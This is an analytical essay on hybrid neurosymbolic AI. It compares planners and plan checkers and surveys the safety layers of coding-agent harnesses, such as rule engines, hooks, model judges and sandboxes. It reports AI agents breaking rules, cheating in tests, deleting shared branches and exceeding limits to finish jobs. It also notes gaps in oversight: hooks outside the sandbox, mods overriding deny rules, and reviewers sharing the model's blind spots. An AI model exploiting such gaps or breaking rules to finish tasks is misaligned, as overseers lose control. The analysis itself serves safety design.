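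*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that models' trouble with impossible tasks is not just due to their age. Among open models with up to 27 billion parameters, larger size and longer reasoning made models better at working out whether an action is allowed and what it changes. But they barely helped with questions about which states an agent can ever reach, which a planner must answer to tell that a goal is impossible. Nobody has shown that the same holds for frontier models.

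Planners also keep a clear lead in finding the shortest plan and proving that it is the shortest, but language models now contribute to that too. In Pereira and colleagues' LeanPlan, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol writes the estimate of the distance to the goal that guides the search, and a proof that this estimate is never too high. The proof checker Lean verifies the proof, and an ordinary search program does the planning. LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks in 13 domains, while Scorpion, the best existing planner of this kind, solved 272. A large part of the gain came from the spanner domain, but LeanPlan was ahead without it. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain, and after that the planner ran without the model.

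### A robot and the Towers of Hanoi

The result that advocates of hybrids cite most often comes from robotics. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Towers of Hanoi with blocks. The robot must rebuild a tower in another place, moving one block at a time and never putting a larger block on a smaller one.

One system tested was π0, an open model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations of the game. The second system, the hybrid, learned from 50 human-labeled demonstrations of simple stacking, from which it derived a list of actions with preconditions and effects. A classical planner then chose the moves, and small neural networks carried them out. A third system was a version of π0 that received a correct plan one step at a time.

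| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, not in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

More reliable movement, rather than the planner, accounts for nearly all of the gap between the hybrid's 95% success rate and π0's 34% on three blocks. Three blocks take seven moves. If each move succeeds independently 87% of the time, all seven succeed in 0.87⁷ = 38% of games, close to what π0 achieved. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 93%, and for π0 with a plan it gives 3%. Duggan and colleagues also report that π0 failed mainly in its movements. The planner probably mattered more with four blocks, where π0 tended to repeat the three-block routine, though π0 still did poorly there when given a correct plan.

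In another test, GPT-5 planned from pictures of the start and the goal. It produced an optimal plan in 42 of 50 cases and an invalid one in the other eight, which a validator would have caught.

The energy figures are striking, and the hybrid also used about a tenth as much energy as π0 during a three-block game, but these results come from one puzzle. The experiment cannot support a claim nearly as broad as the title of Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*. Marcus welcomes the study in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, but concedes that its hybrid is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires.

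Some hybrids are slightly less specialised. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that reads images supplies facts about a simulated home, and a search program finds the actions. The combination completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. It worked with small models, but the search still depended on an explicit description of what each action does.

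### Checking a plan that a model has written

Other systems let the model do the planning and apply the symbolic part afterwards. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) built one such system, *VeriPlan*, for people with no training in logic. In their example, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives, here called Ann, Ben and Cara, from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. Ben can't be left alone with either Ann or Cara.

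GPT-4 writes a plan and translates the rules into temporal logic. The system turns the logic back into English for the user to confirm or correct. The user can then set how strict each rule is. A model checker tests the plan and reports any broken rule to both the user and GPT-4, which tries again.

A plan that begins by escorting Ann fails at once because it leaves Ben with Cara. The counsellor has to take Ben first, go back alone, and bring Ann. She then takes Ben back with her, brings Cara, goes back alone again, and fetches Ben. Plausible-sounding plans tend to leave out steps like the fourth of these seven trips, which is surprising because it takes Ben the wrong way.

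In a 12-person study, participants rated the plans and the experience more highly with the checking features than without them. The study was small and measured opinions rather than how many bad plans the system stopped. The translation can also go wrong, as with any formalisation. For example, somebody has to decide whether Ann and Ben are "alone together" when Cara is in the room.

### Which part is likelier to last

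The best reason to keep a planner is completeness. A search that has covered every reachable state can show that a goal is impossible, whereas a language model that finds no plan may have missed one. This is useful when an agent under pressure to finish might otherwise try something reckless. Planners also need little compute. Corrêa and colleagues' baselines typically needed seconds on a single processor core for the tasks they solved, while the language models needed clusters of graphics chips.

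Planners no longer have much of an advantage in producing output that can be inspected. Gemini and GPT-5 wrote their plans in the same notation as the planners, and the same validator checked them.

However, someone has to write a description of the problem for the planner. *TESS* (2026) points out that classical planners depend heavily on experts for this, and few users will write out preconditions and effects to book a holiday. A model can start from an ordinary request. It can also draft the description and pass it to a planner, but this loses some of the planner's efficiency. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models that called a planner as a tool were considerably slower than the same models reasoning alone. If models keep improving, they will probably do most everyday planning themselves and use a search program only for the occasional problem that needs one, such as timetabling a railway.

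The plan checker has better prospects, because its usefulness doesn't depend on the model being bad at planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 245 counts only plans that VAL accepted. The model's output didn't guarantee which plans were valid, so a company would have had to check them before acting on them. Checking a plan takes little compute, and the same checker works for plans from a model, a planner or a person. A model could become so reliable that nobody bothers to check its plans, but that is much harder than matching a classical planner, which models have already done on some tests.

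A checker needs the same kind of description as a planner, though. LeanPlan tests a task against its stated assumptions before it starts, which exposed a mistake in the competition's own training set, where a robot stood on a tile that the file also listed as empty. That kind of test works for lifts, warehouses and floor tiles, but not for an agent with a shell, because a program often can't tell in advance what a command will do. A rule engine can still check some preconditions just before each action, as the airline's does when it looks up who owns a ticket. Plan checking in a general-purpose agent will most likely take this form. It would have saved the database in the opening example only if somebody had thought to write a rule against deleting the old copy before the new one was complete.

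## What leading agents contain today, and how that is changing

Commercial agents already check many actions just before they happen. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 29 recurring design patterns found in the source code of eleven agents. These include permission rules and command parsers, but no classical planner or formal verifier. Several products offer a "plan mode", in which the language model writes the plan while the harness stops it from editing files. The symbolic parts of these agents mostly restrict what the model can do or give it tools, and only the restrictions have much to do with safety.

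### Eleven agents, read twice

Four of the eleven systems come from companies that also train models: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Mistral Vibe. The others are open-source projects. Together, the eleven systems contain roughly four million lines of code. The researchers compared how each system runs its loop, defines its tools, manages memory and controls risky actions. They had kept copies of eight of the systems from a study in April 2026, so in July they could compare versions of the same products three months apart.

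Source code shows that a rule exists, but not how often it stops anything. The researchers didn't run common tests on the systems or rank them, and nearly all the systems are for programming. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so they used a leaked copy that had circulated since March and could follow later changes only through release notes. (Marcus based his account of Claude Code as a hybrid on the same leak.) They revised three of their main April observations and corrected some mistakes, such as naming the wrong language for Codex's rules. They expect details such as tool counts to go out of date within weeks, but the broad structure to last longer.

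### Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI

An agent that has repaired a program might then propose `git push`, which would publish the new version to a shared server. Codex has four layers that could stop the command.

The first is a rule engine. Its rules are in Starlark, a small programming language, and each one gives the start of a command and a decision to allow it, forbid it or ask. A rule can carry its own test cases:

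```
prefix_rule(
    pattern   = ["git", "push"],
    decision  = "prompt",
    match     = [["git", "push", "origin"]],
    not_match = [["git", "status"]],
)
```

Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. If the author had listed `git -C . push` as a command the rule should match, the check would fail, showing that the rule misses it. The check can't find spellings the author never thought of.

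The second layer is hooks, which are points in the loop where the harness runs a user-supplied program. A hook that runs just before a tool call can block the call. The third layer is Guardian, a separate language-model session that reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. It compares the exact action with a written policy and returns a verdict in a fixed format. If Guardian times out or returns a malformed verdict, the harness treats that as a refusal.

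The last layer is an operating-system sandbox, available on Linux, macOS and Windows. A push that Guardian wrongly approved would still fail if it ran in a sandbox without network access.

The rules and the sandbox are symbolic. Guardian is neural because it is a model judge, but the harness follows a written rule when a verdict is missing or malformed. A hook can be symbolic or neural, depending on what the user attaches to it.

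Claude Code has a similar arrangement. Barbaste and colleagues describe three layers: hooks, a neural classifier and a dialog that prompts the user. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), a guide checked against Anthropic's documentation in November, explains that Claude Code looks through its written permission rules for a matching "deny" rule first, then "ask", then "allow". A rule that denies every command beginning with `aws` therefore overrides one that allows a specific `aws` command.

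Claude Code's sandbox is optional. It covers shell commands, with some exceptions, and doesn't run directly on Windows. The built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow the permission rules instead. Hooks also run outside it, with the user's full access, so a badly written hook can do damage that the sandbox would have prevented.

Gemini CLI relies on user-selected modes. In plan mode, the model can use only read-only tools. In the default mode, the harness asks the user before each tool call. Another mode approves edits automatically, and "YOLO" mode approves everything. Written policies determine which folders and servers each mode can reach, and the harness removes passwords and keys from a command's environment before running it. Gemini CLI has sandboxes for the same three operating systems as Codex, but the study describes no model judge that approves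 actions. Google ended the service for consumers in June 2026 and is moving to a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI.

The table shows the corresponding parts of all eleven systems. A dash means that the study describes no such layer.

| System | Written rules or limits | Model judge of actions | Operating-system or container isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission rules, hooks | Yes | Optional |
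| Codex | Starlark rules, hooks | Yes | Built in |
| Gemini CLI | Modes and policies | – | Built in |
| Mistral Vibe | Rules for commands, files and web addresses | – | – |
| OpenHands | Checks for dangerous commands | Yes | Containers or remote machines |
| Hermes | Lists of dangerous commands | Optional | Only in some settings |
| OpenCode | Rules for parsed commands | – | – |
| OpenClaw | Access scopes and approval gates | – | – |
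| Pi | Trust setting for projects | – | Optional extension |
| Aider | Confirmation prompts | – | – |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Limits on steps, cost and time | – | Optional |

Developers disagree about how much protection a harness should include. In April, only the two largest systems had sandboxes for all three operating systems, which suggested that products add them as they grow. But the July study found that two similarly large systems, Hermes and OpenCode, had no operating-system sandbox of their own. Pi's developers deliberately leave one out, arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

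Hermes always blocks a short list of commands, such as those that erase the whole disk, even if the user has turned off every other check. It reads the setting for those other checks only once, at startup, so an instruction hidden in a file can't turn them off later.

None of the eleven systems' prompts includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the developers rely instead on the model's training and on any filters the model's provider runs. Removing every rule and sandbox from these harnesses would probably increase accidents and successful hijackings but have little effect on how often the model complies with harmful requests.

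### What changed in one quarter

Nine of the eleven systems now have hooks, all except Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent. In April, hooks that users could program were a distinctive feature of Claude Code. That count overstates the growth, because the study added three of the nine systems (Hermes, Pi and OpenCode) only in July. But developers did add hooks to systems already in the study. Codex now uses Claude Code's names for the events that trigger a hook, and Mistral Vibe has new hooks that can block or rewrite a tool call.

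A hook does nothing until somebody attaches a program to it. A shop could attach a program that enforces its refund limit, while another company might attach one that tidies the layout of code. OpenHands also allows another agent to act as the hook. The spread of hooks therefore shows that developers now let users add written rules, but it doesn't show that users have added any.

Hooks also let outsiders apply rules across products. Omnigent, a program from the software company Databricks, runs other companies' agents and enforces one set of policies on them, partly through the agents' own hooks. In its main example, a coordinating agent must have each piece of code reviewed by an agent from a different vendor. But that requirement appears only in the coordinator's prompt. The enforced policies limit other things, such as how many agents it can start.

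Barbaste and colleagues also report that rules about behaviour are moving from prompts into configuration, where software can enforce them. Some examples fit this description well. Mistral Vibe's plan mode used to depend on the prompt alone, but the harness now lets the model write only to the plan file. Companies can set restrictions for Codex that employees can't loosen.

The study's best-known example fits less well. In April, most of the prompts told the model not to commit changes (save them to the project's permanent history) unless the user asked. By July, Mistral Vibe's prompt explained how to commit, and the newest Codex prompts didn't mention committing. The researchers link the Codex change to a setting called `codex_git_commit`, but they also found it was no longer in use. OpenAI seems to have dropped the rule, perhaps because newer models behave acceptably without it. Still,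 none of the prompts permits an agent to push on its own initiative.

Rules can also look enforced when they aren't. According to the tool description that OpenCode gives the model, the editing tool will fail unless the model has read the file first. The researchers looked for code that enforces this and found none.

The third trend concerns how strictly a harness interprets an edit. In Claude Code, the model supplies the old text and its replacement, and the program makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. More tolerant harnesses accept a near match. This lets an edit succeed when the model gets a few spaces wrong, but it could also change the wrong passage. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so one would expect strict tools to replace tolerant ones.

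The evidence for that is thin. It comes mainly from Mistral Vibe, which the study describes as having moved from tolerant to exact matching. But according to a footnote in the study, the old version used near matches only to write more helpful error messages, never to make edits. Gemini CLI has instead become more tolerant, and now uses a language model to repair failed edits. Hermes and OpenCode both accept near matches, which makes sense for harnesses that also have to work with weaker models.

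Model judges have spread too. In April, according to Barbaste and colleagues, Claude Code was the only one of the eight systems with a classifier for approvals. By July, Codex had a model judge called Guardian. Hermes has an optional judge, and its developers credit Codex for the idea in a code comment.

### Claude Code's default reviewer is now a model

Anthropic has gone further with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user, as its *Permission modes* describes. Developers initially had to turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It then became the default starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, at first only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. That extension came between late August, when Soldani checked version 2.1.246, and mid-November,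 when Soldani checked version 2.1.322.

Anthropic's explanation is mostly about effort. Users approve nearly all permission prompts, so the prompts provided less oversight than they appeared to. In an engineering post, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The company's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes deleted branches on a shared code server. Anthropic expects auto mode to become safer as the classifier covers more cases and models' judgment improves.

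Anthropic specifies that written "deny" rules and explicit "ask" rules still apply before the classifier, blocking an action or prompting the user. If the owner of the code has denied `git push`, the command is blocked before the classifier evaluates it. But the same settings can also list the web domains and code repositories that an organisation trusts, and the classifier, a neural network, interprets that list. Moving a policy from the prompt into a settings file therefore doesn't always make it symbolic.

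The rules also have exceptions. Users can install "mods", pieces of code that run inside Claude Code. On a personal machine with no company settings, a mod can approve an action that a "deny" rule forbids. Soldani also points out that no single rule covers publishing. An agent might publish through the shell, a browser or a connected service, and each route needs its own rule.

This evidence partly supports the view that developers keep written controls as models improve. Anthropic still maintains its rule engine, and companies can impose settings that their employees can't override. In a default session, however, the sandbox is off and the user may have written no rules, so the classifier probably does most of the reviewing. Claude Code is still a hybrid, but if testers removed its symbolic parts, the classifier might catch much of what those parts would have caught.

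Evidence about consumer agents is scarcer. The study does not cover the assistants that large companies sell to the public, and its nearest case is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through more than 20 messaging services. OpenClaw limits what each connection may do, requires new contacts to be approved before they can message it, and requires approval for some browser actions. It has no operating-system sandbox.

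### An agent in about a hundred lines

Mini-SWE-Agent, from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, has almost none of this machinery. The model writes a shell command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and this repeats until the model signals that it is finished. The core is about 100 lines of Python, although the whole package is closer to 5,000. It has no permission rules by default, but the harness stops after a set number of steps or a set cost, and more recent versions also stop after a time limit or too many malformed replies. The harness enforces these limits whether or not the model follows instructions, so Mini-SWE-Agent would pass that part of Macedo's test for a harness, which shows how little the test requires.

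It nevertheless does well on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults reported in public software projects. These are the scores that developers had published by spring 2026:

| System | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 77.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | at least 74% |
| Claude Code | 72.7% |
| Codex | 69.1% |

The developers used different models and tested them at different times, so the ranking means little. Barbaste and colleagues dropped the scores from their main comparison for this reason. But the figures show that a capable model can repair roughly three-quarters of these faults with little more than a loop and a shell.

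The researchers argue from this that companies build elaborate harnesses "not because models need it for task completion" but because users need safety, reliability and a convenient way to work. The makeup of the code gives this some support. About three-fifths of OpenCode's source, excluding tests, is terminal, web and desktop interfaces and similar software. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million in one quarter, and the additions included a plugin marketplace and live voice as well as Guardian.

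There is also evidence against the first half of the conclusion. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) cites work on SWE-agent, an earlier research system, in which redesigning the tools raised scores substantially with the same model. Barbaste and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who started with an agent that had only a shell and used software to improve the harness automatically. The final version repaired 71.9% of the faults. When they tested the changes separately, long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, better tools 3.3, and code that runs between steps 2.2, while a new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. Models can evidently finish most tasks without these additions, but they finish more with the improved harness.

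### Code that helps and code that limits

Some of an agent's code helps the model finish its task, and some limits what the model can do. If a developer removes a limit, the agent can do more, including more damage, whereas removing helpful code makes it complete fewer tasks.

Text search is very useful to an agent and doesn't restrict it at all. The systems that search a codebase do so with ordinary symbolic programs that match exact words and patterns, and none uses a neural index of the code. A sandbox restricts the agent but usually doesn't help it repair a fault. Some components both help and restrict the agent. If the model changes code and tries to finish without running a fresh check, Hermes can send it back to work, which may improve the repair and also makes an unfounded claim of success less likely. Hong and colleagues' airline rules also did both, because a refusal that came with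 a reason sometimes led the agent to the right action.

Better models could make much of the code that helps them unnecessary. For example, a model that never misquotes a file doesn't need an editing tool that tolerates inexact quotes. Limits on what a model can do are less likely to become unnecessary, because a model that is better at repairing programs may still delete the wrong branch, and its owner will probably have given it more access.

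Mini-SWE-Agent's score is therefore evidence only about how much a harness helps an agent complete tasks. SWE-bench measures whether the agent repaired the fault, not whether it also read a password file or sent data to a stranger, so a harness with strong limits doesn't score higher for them. The score can't show that the limits in Codex or Claude Code are unnecessary.

The study also does not show that they work. Barbaste and colleagues did not measure accidents, and they infer the companies' motives from what the code does, without having interviewed the engineers. Neither they nor Gu ran the experiment that the contribution claim needs, but it looks feasible, because Gu argues that the part of a harness that checks and governs actions is one of the easiest to switch off without changing the model.

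## The argument that better models will make explicit rules unnecessary

Anthropic expects the model that now reviews Claude Code's actions to become safer as models' judgment improves. Extended to every symbolic component, that expectation becomes an argument for doing without them:

1. General methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge.
2. Models will keep improving in this way into the 2030s.
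3. Better models also behave more safely, by the same route that makes them better at everything else.
4. Rule engines, verifiers and planners take effort to build and make a system less flexible.
5. So the developers of leading systems will drop them.

If the conclusion is right, the presence claim will be false by 2035 and perhaps by 2030. The contribution and reliance claims would also be false, because a component that isn't there can't prevent harm or support a proof.

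### What Sutton's lesson covers

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew the argument's historical premise from seventy years of AI research. Most computer chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, methods that encoded human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.

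Sutton's explanation is mostly economic. Researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their systems to get better results now. Those gains level off, while computing becomes much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake methods that depend on their designers' knowledge.

Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, "search and learning". Symbolic programs can use search, so the essay isn't quite a case for neural networks over symbolic programs, though people often cite it as one. The 1997 chess program was symbolic, since it applied exact rules to explicit positions, and learning played little part in it. A classical planner also works by search, so the essay counts against the hand-written description of the world that a planner needs, and against projects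 such as Cyc, but not against searching.

A $200 refund limit records what a shop's owner will permit, not a theory about how to handle complaints well. More computation would not reveal that the owner chose $200 rather than $250, so somebody has to supply the number. Chess programs likewise all keep the rule that bishops move diagonally, even though they have largely replaced hand-written advice about good positions with learned judgment.

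A defender can answer that the owner only has to put the number in the prompt, and a good enough model will comply with it. This is fair, but it depends on how reliably models follow instructions, which the history of chess and speech recognition doesn't show. Sutton's essay is about capability and does not mention safety.

### Three years of AI mathematics

Mathematics is the best recent test of the historical premise, because AI systems went from relying heavily on symbolic help to using very little of it in one year.

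In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof's neural network then proposed steps, a search program tried combinations of them, and the proof checker Lean accepted or rejected the results. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program deduced what followed. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

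A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Neither used the hand translation, separate search program or geometry engine of the year before, much as Sutton would have predicted.

Then, in 2026, Lean returned. Claude and Levent Alpöge produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, which independent checkers verified.

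| Job | 2024 olympiad | 2025 olympiad | 2026 Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the problem formally | People | Not needed | People, in an existing library |
| Finding the proof | Neural networks with symbolic search or deduction | Language model | Language model, guided by a mathematician |
| Checking the proof | Lean, or the geometry engine | Human judges | Lean and independent checkers |

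Models took over the work of finding proofs and still do it. Checking moved from Lean to people and then back to programs, because a judge can read an olympiad proof in an afternoon but nobody can read 17 million lines. The 2025 systems could do without a symbolic checker only because their proofs were short enough for people to mark. Better models have therefore made the checker more useful, at least in mathematics, and as they improve, more of their output will be too long or too difficult for people to check.

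The defender's best reply is that the checkers found nothing wrong, so the hypothesis would have been just as true if everyone had taken Claude's word for it. People may one day accept a strong model's proofs the way they accept a calculator's arithmetic. But the checks were quick, so skipping them would save very little, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that for a result this important.

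### A symbolic program that costs almost nothing

A small counterexample to the historical premise comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and concerns cost. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can code the rules in advance, and a few examples are too little data for ordinary training. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, typically in two or three minutes.

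Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It repeatedly varies and selects candidate programs in search of the shortest one that explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles at $0.000035 each. Its score was about level with those of the three best entries in the 2025 contest, and it was more than 5,000 times cheaper. Combined with the contest's winning neural solver, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

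This is a modest result. The comparison with the contest entries is loose because they were scored on a private set of puzzles, and it doesn't extend to frontier models because the entries had to run on limited hardware. AlexNot also fails on more than six puzzles in seven. It is only partly an exception to Sutton's lesson, because it combines search, one of his two general methods, with built-in pattern-matchers, the sort of human knowledge he warns against. Case and Danger themselves don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

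Neural methods are also getting cheaper quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has fallen. Epoch estimates that it falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 5,000-fold cost difference would disappear in a little over three years if the symbolic program's costs stayed the same. A cost advantage over neural networks is therefore a poor reason to expect symbolic problem-solvers to last. It may matter more for components that have to run on every action an agent takes, such as permission rules, because developers have little reason to remove a rule that costs almost nothing.

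### Whether models will keep improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was roughly an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on this index in November, above both the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend, though they caution that this is only one data point.

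Some of this progress now comes from AI systems doing AI research. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). It still changed some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect that at some point in 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress.

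Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts rest on benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks that AI completes in their daily work. Naam found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only a year and a half if the real horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, so the gap is widening.

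The trend in METR's own data looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

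Gary Marcus is more sceptical. According to the summary of Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 software conference interview, he expects that human-level AI still needs breakthroughs in world models, reasoning about time and space, and learning structure from raw data, and that these will take at least a decade. The record of the past two years does not favour that view. The view is also hard to test, because he counts an agent's harness as symbolic AI, so further progress by models in harnesses would not prove him wrong.

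The case against explicit rules doesn't need the boldest forecasts. If the horizon doubled only once a year from now on, it would still be over 400 hours, or about eleven working weeks, by the end of 2030. The premise that models will keep improving is probably true in some form.

Where models improve matters more to this argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the recent speed-up may be weaker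 on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so models are improving on both kinds of task, but at different rates.

Models improve fastest where a program can check the result, which is also where a programmer could have written a rule. They improve more slowly at judgments such as whether another team still needs a file, which no rule engine handles well either. This pattern is awkward for both sides of the dispute. It also means that symbolic checkers have helped to produce the progress that is supposed to make them redundant. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that a checker used in training stays with the developer, and the customer receives only a network.

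### Being right every time

Safety depends on how often a model fails, so an average score can be misleading. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming.

The 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill and differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. Its pass rate, calculated from those answers, is how often it would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they passed only 85.8% of families on average. Requiring consistency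 also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when it had to be right every time.

When the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, gave a wrong answer, it was nearly always on the same few questions. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If each try had been independent, it would have answered a question correctly 16 times in a row about 70% of the time, but its errors were concentrated, so it did this 92.4% of the time. Giving it four tries instead of one raised its chance of at least one correct answer only to 97.9%. More of the weaker models' failures were on questions they answered correctly on other tries.

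Testers can find a repeatable failure and have the developer train it away, but an attacker who finds it first can exploit it repeatedly. Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same questions. Of the 18 models, 15 failed one question about spatial arrangement, although they had little trouble with the other three questions in its family. A second model that reviews the first model's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, could therefore share some of its blind spots. A coded rule also has gaps, but they come from what its author forgot and are less likely to coincide with the model's.

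Defenders of scaling have several good replies, and Kelly and colleagues supply most of them. The exam includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. The models had no tools. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects in a picture, and a refund agent seldom needs to count objects in pictures. On the mathematical and rule-following families, which include strict instructions about format, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3%. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Working without help, they correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they were given, and they had only one try at one question from each family.

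Newer models also did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.4% of families and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, so the share of failed families fell by more than half. This is the study's strongest evidence that reliability improves with ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra passed only 74.3% when the researchers set it to low effort, which makes it reason less before answering. That setting costs less, so companies that run millions of requests have a reason to choose it.

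The improvement may be slower for agents. Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues, who found that agents' consistency between runs had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

### Whether newer models break fewer rules

Answering correctly is different from obeying a rule, because a model can understand a limit and still exceed it to finish a job. The evidence on rule-following is encouraging overall. GPT-5 broke the airline's rules less than half as often as GPT-4o, and the best models in *Unfinished-Bench* broke few rules, even those that appeared only in documents. But persistence, which developers want for long tasks, made agents break more rules.

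Two sets of results suggest that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model obey rules. Gemini 4 Neon answered 96.8% of the easy questions correctly on a single try, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8%. Yet Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often in Gray Swan's tests. These are only two models, and the tests measure different things, but what the developer trains for seems to matter a great deal.

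The best response is that training a model to behave well is itself a case of learning beating hand-built rules. OpenAI reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of cheating to 0.8% by some method, and if the method works, other companies can copy it. The premise is then only that developers can train safe behaviour into a model, not that it appears by itself. This weaker premise is plausible for ordinary mistakes and everyday temptations.

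The argument is less plausible for rare and expensive failures. Suppose a shop's agent exceeded the refund limit in 0.8% of requests, and the owner would accept one breach in a million. The rate would have to fall 8,000-fold, which takes 13 halvings. If it halved twice a year from now on, the agent would reach the owner's target in mid-2033. Testers would then have to confirm the rate by trial, which is unnecessary for the two lines of code that enforce the limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a breach, and the result would apply only to requests like the ones they tried.

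A defender might say that this example was chosen to favor code, because code is good at enforcing numerical limits. Most of a shop's decisions aren't like that, and for those no symbolic method works as well as a model with a low error rate. This is true, so better models can reduce harm a great deal without making the two lines pointless.

### What explicit components cost

Plenty of evidence supports the premise that symbolic components take effort and reduce flexibility. For example, agents failed some tasks under FIDES, and a sandbox needs upkeep. Mini-SWE-Agent does well with almost none of these components.

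But some explicit components are far more burdensome than others. The airline agent completed at least as many tasks with its rules enforced, and a spending limit takes minutes to write. Components with so little burden are worth keeping even if they don't prevent much harm, so we can't conclude that developers will drop explicit components just because some are burdensome.

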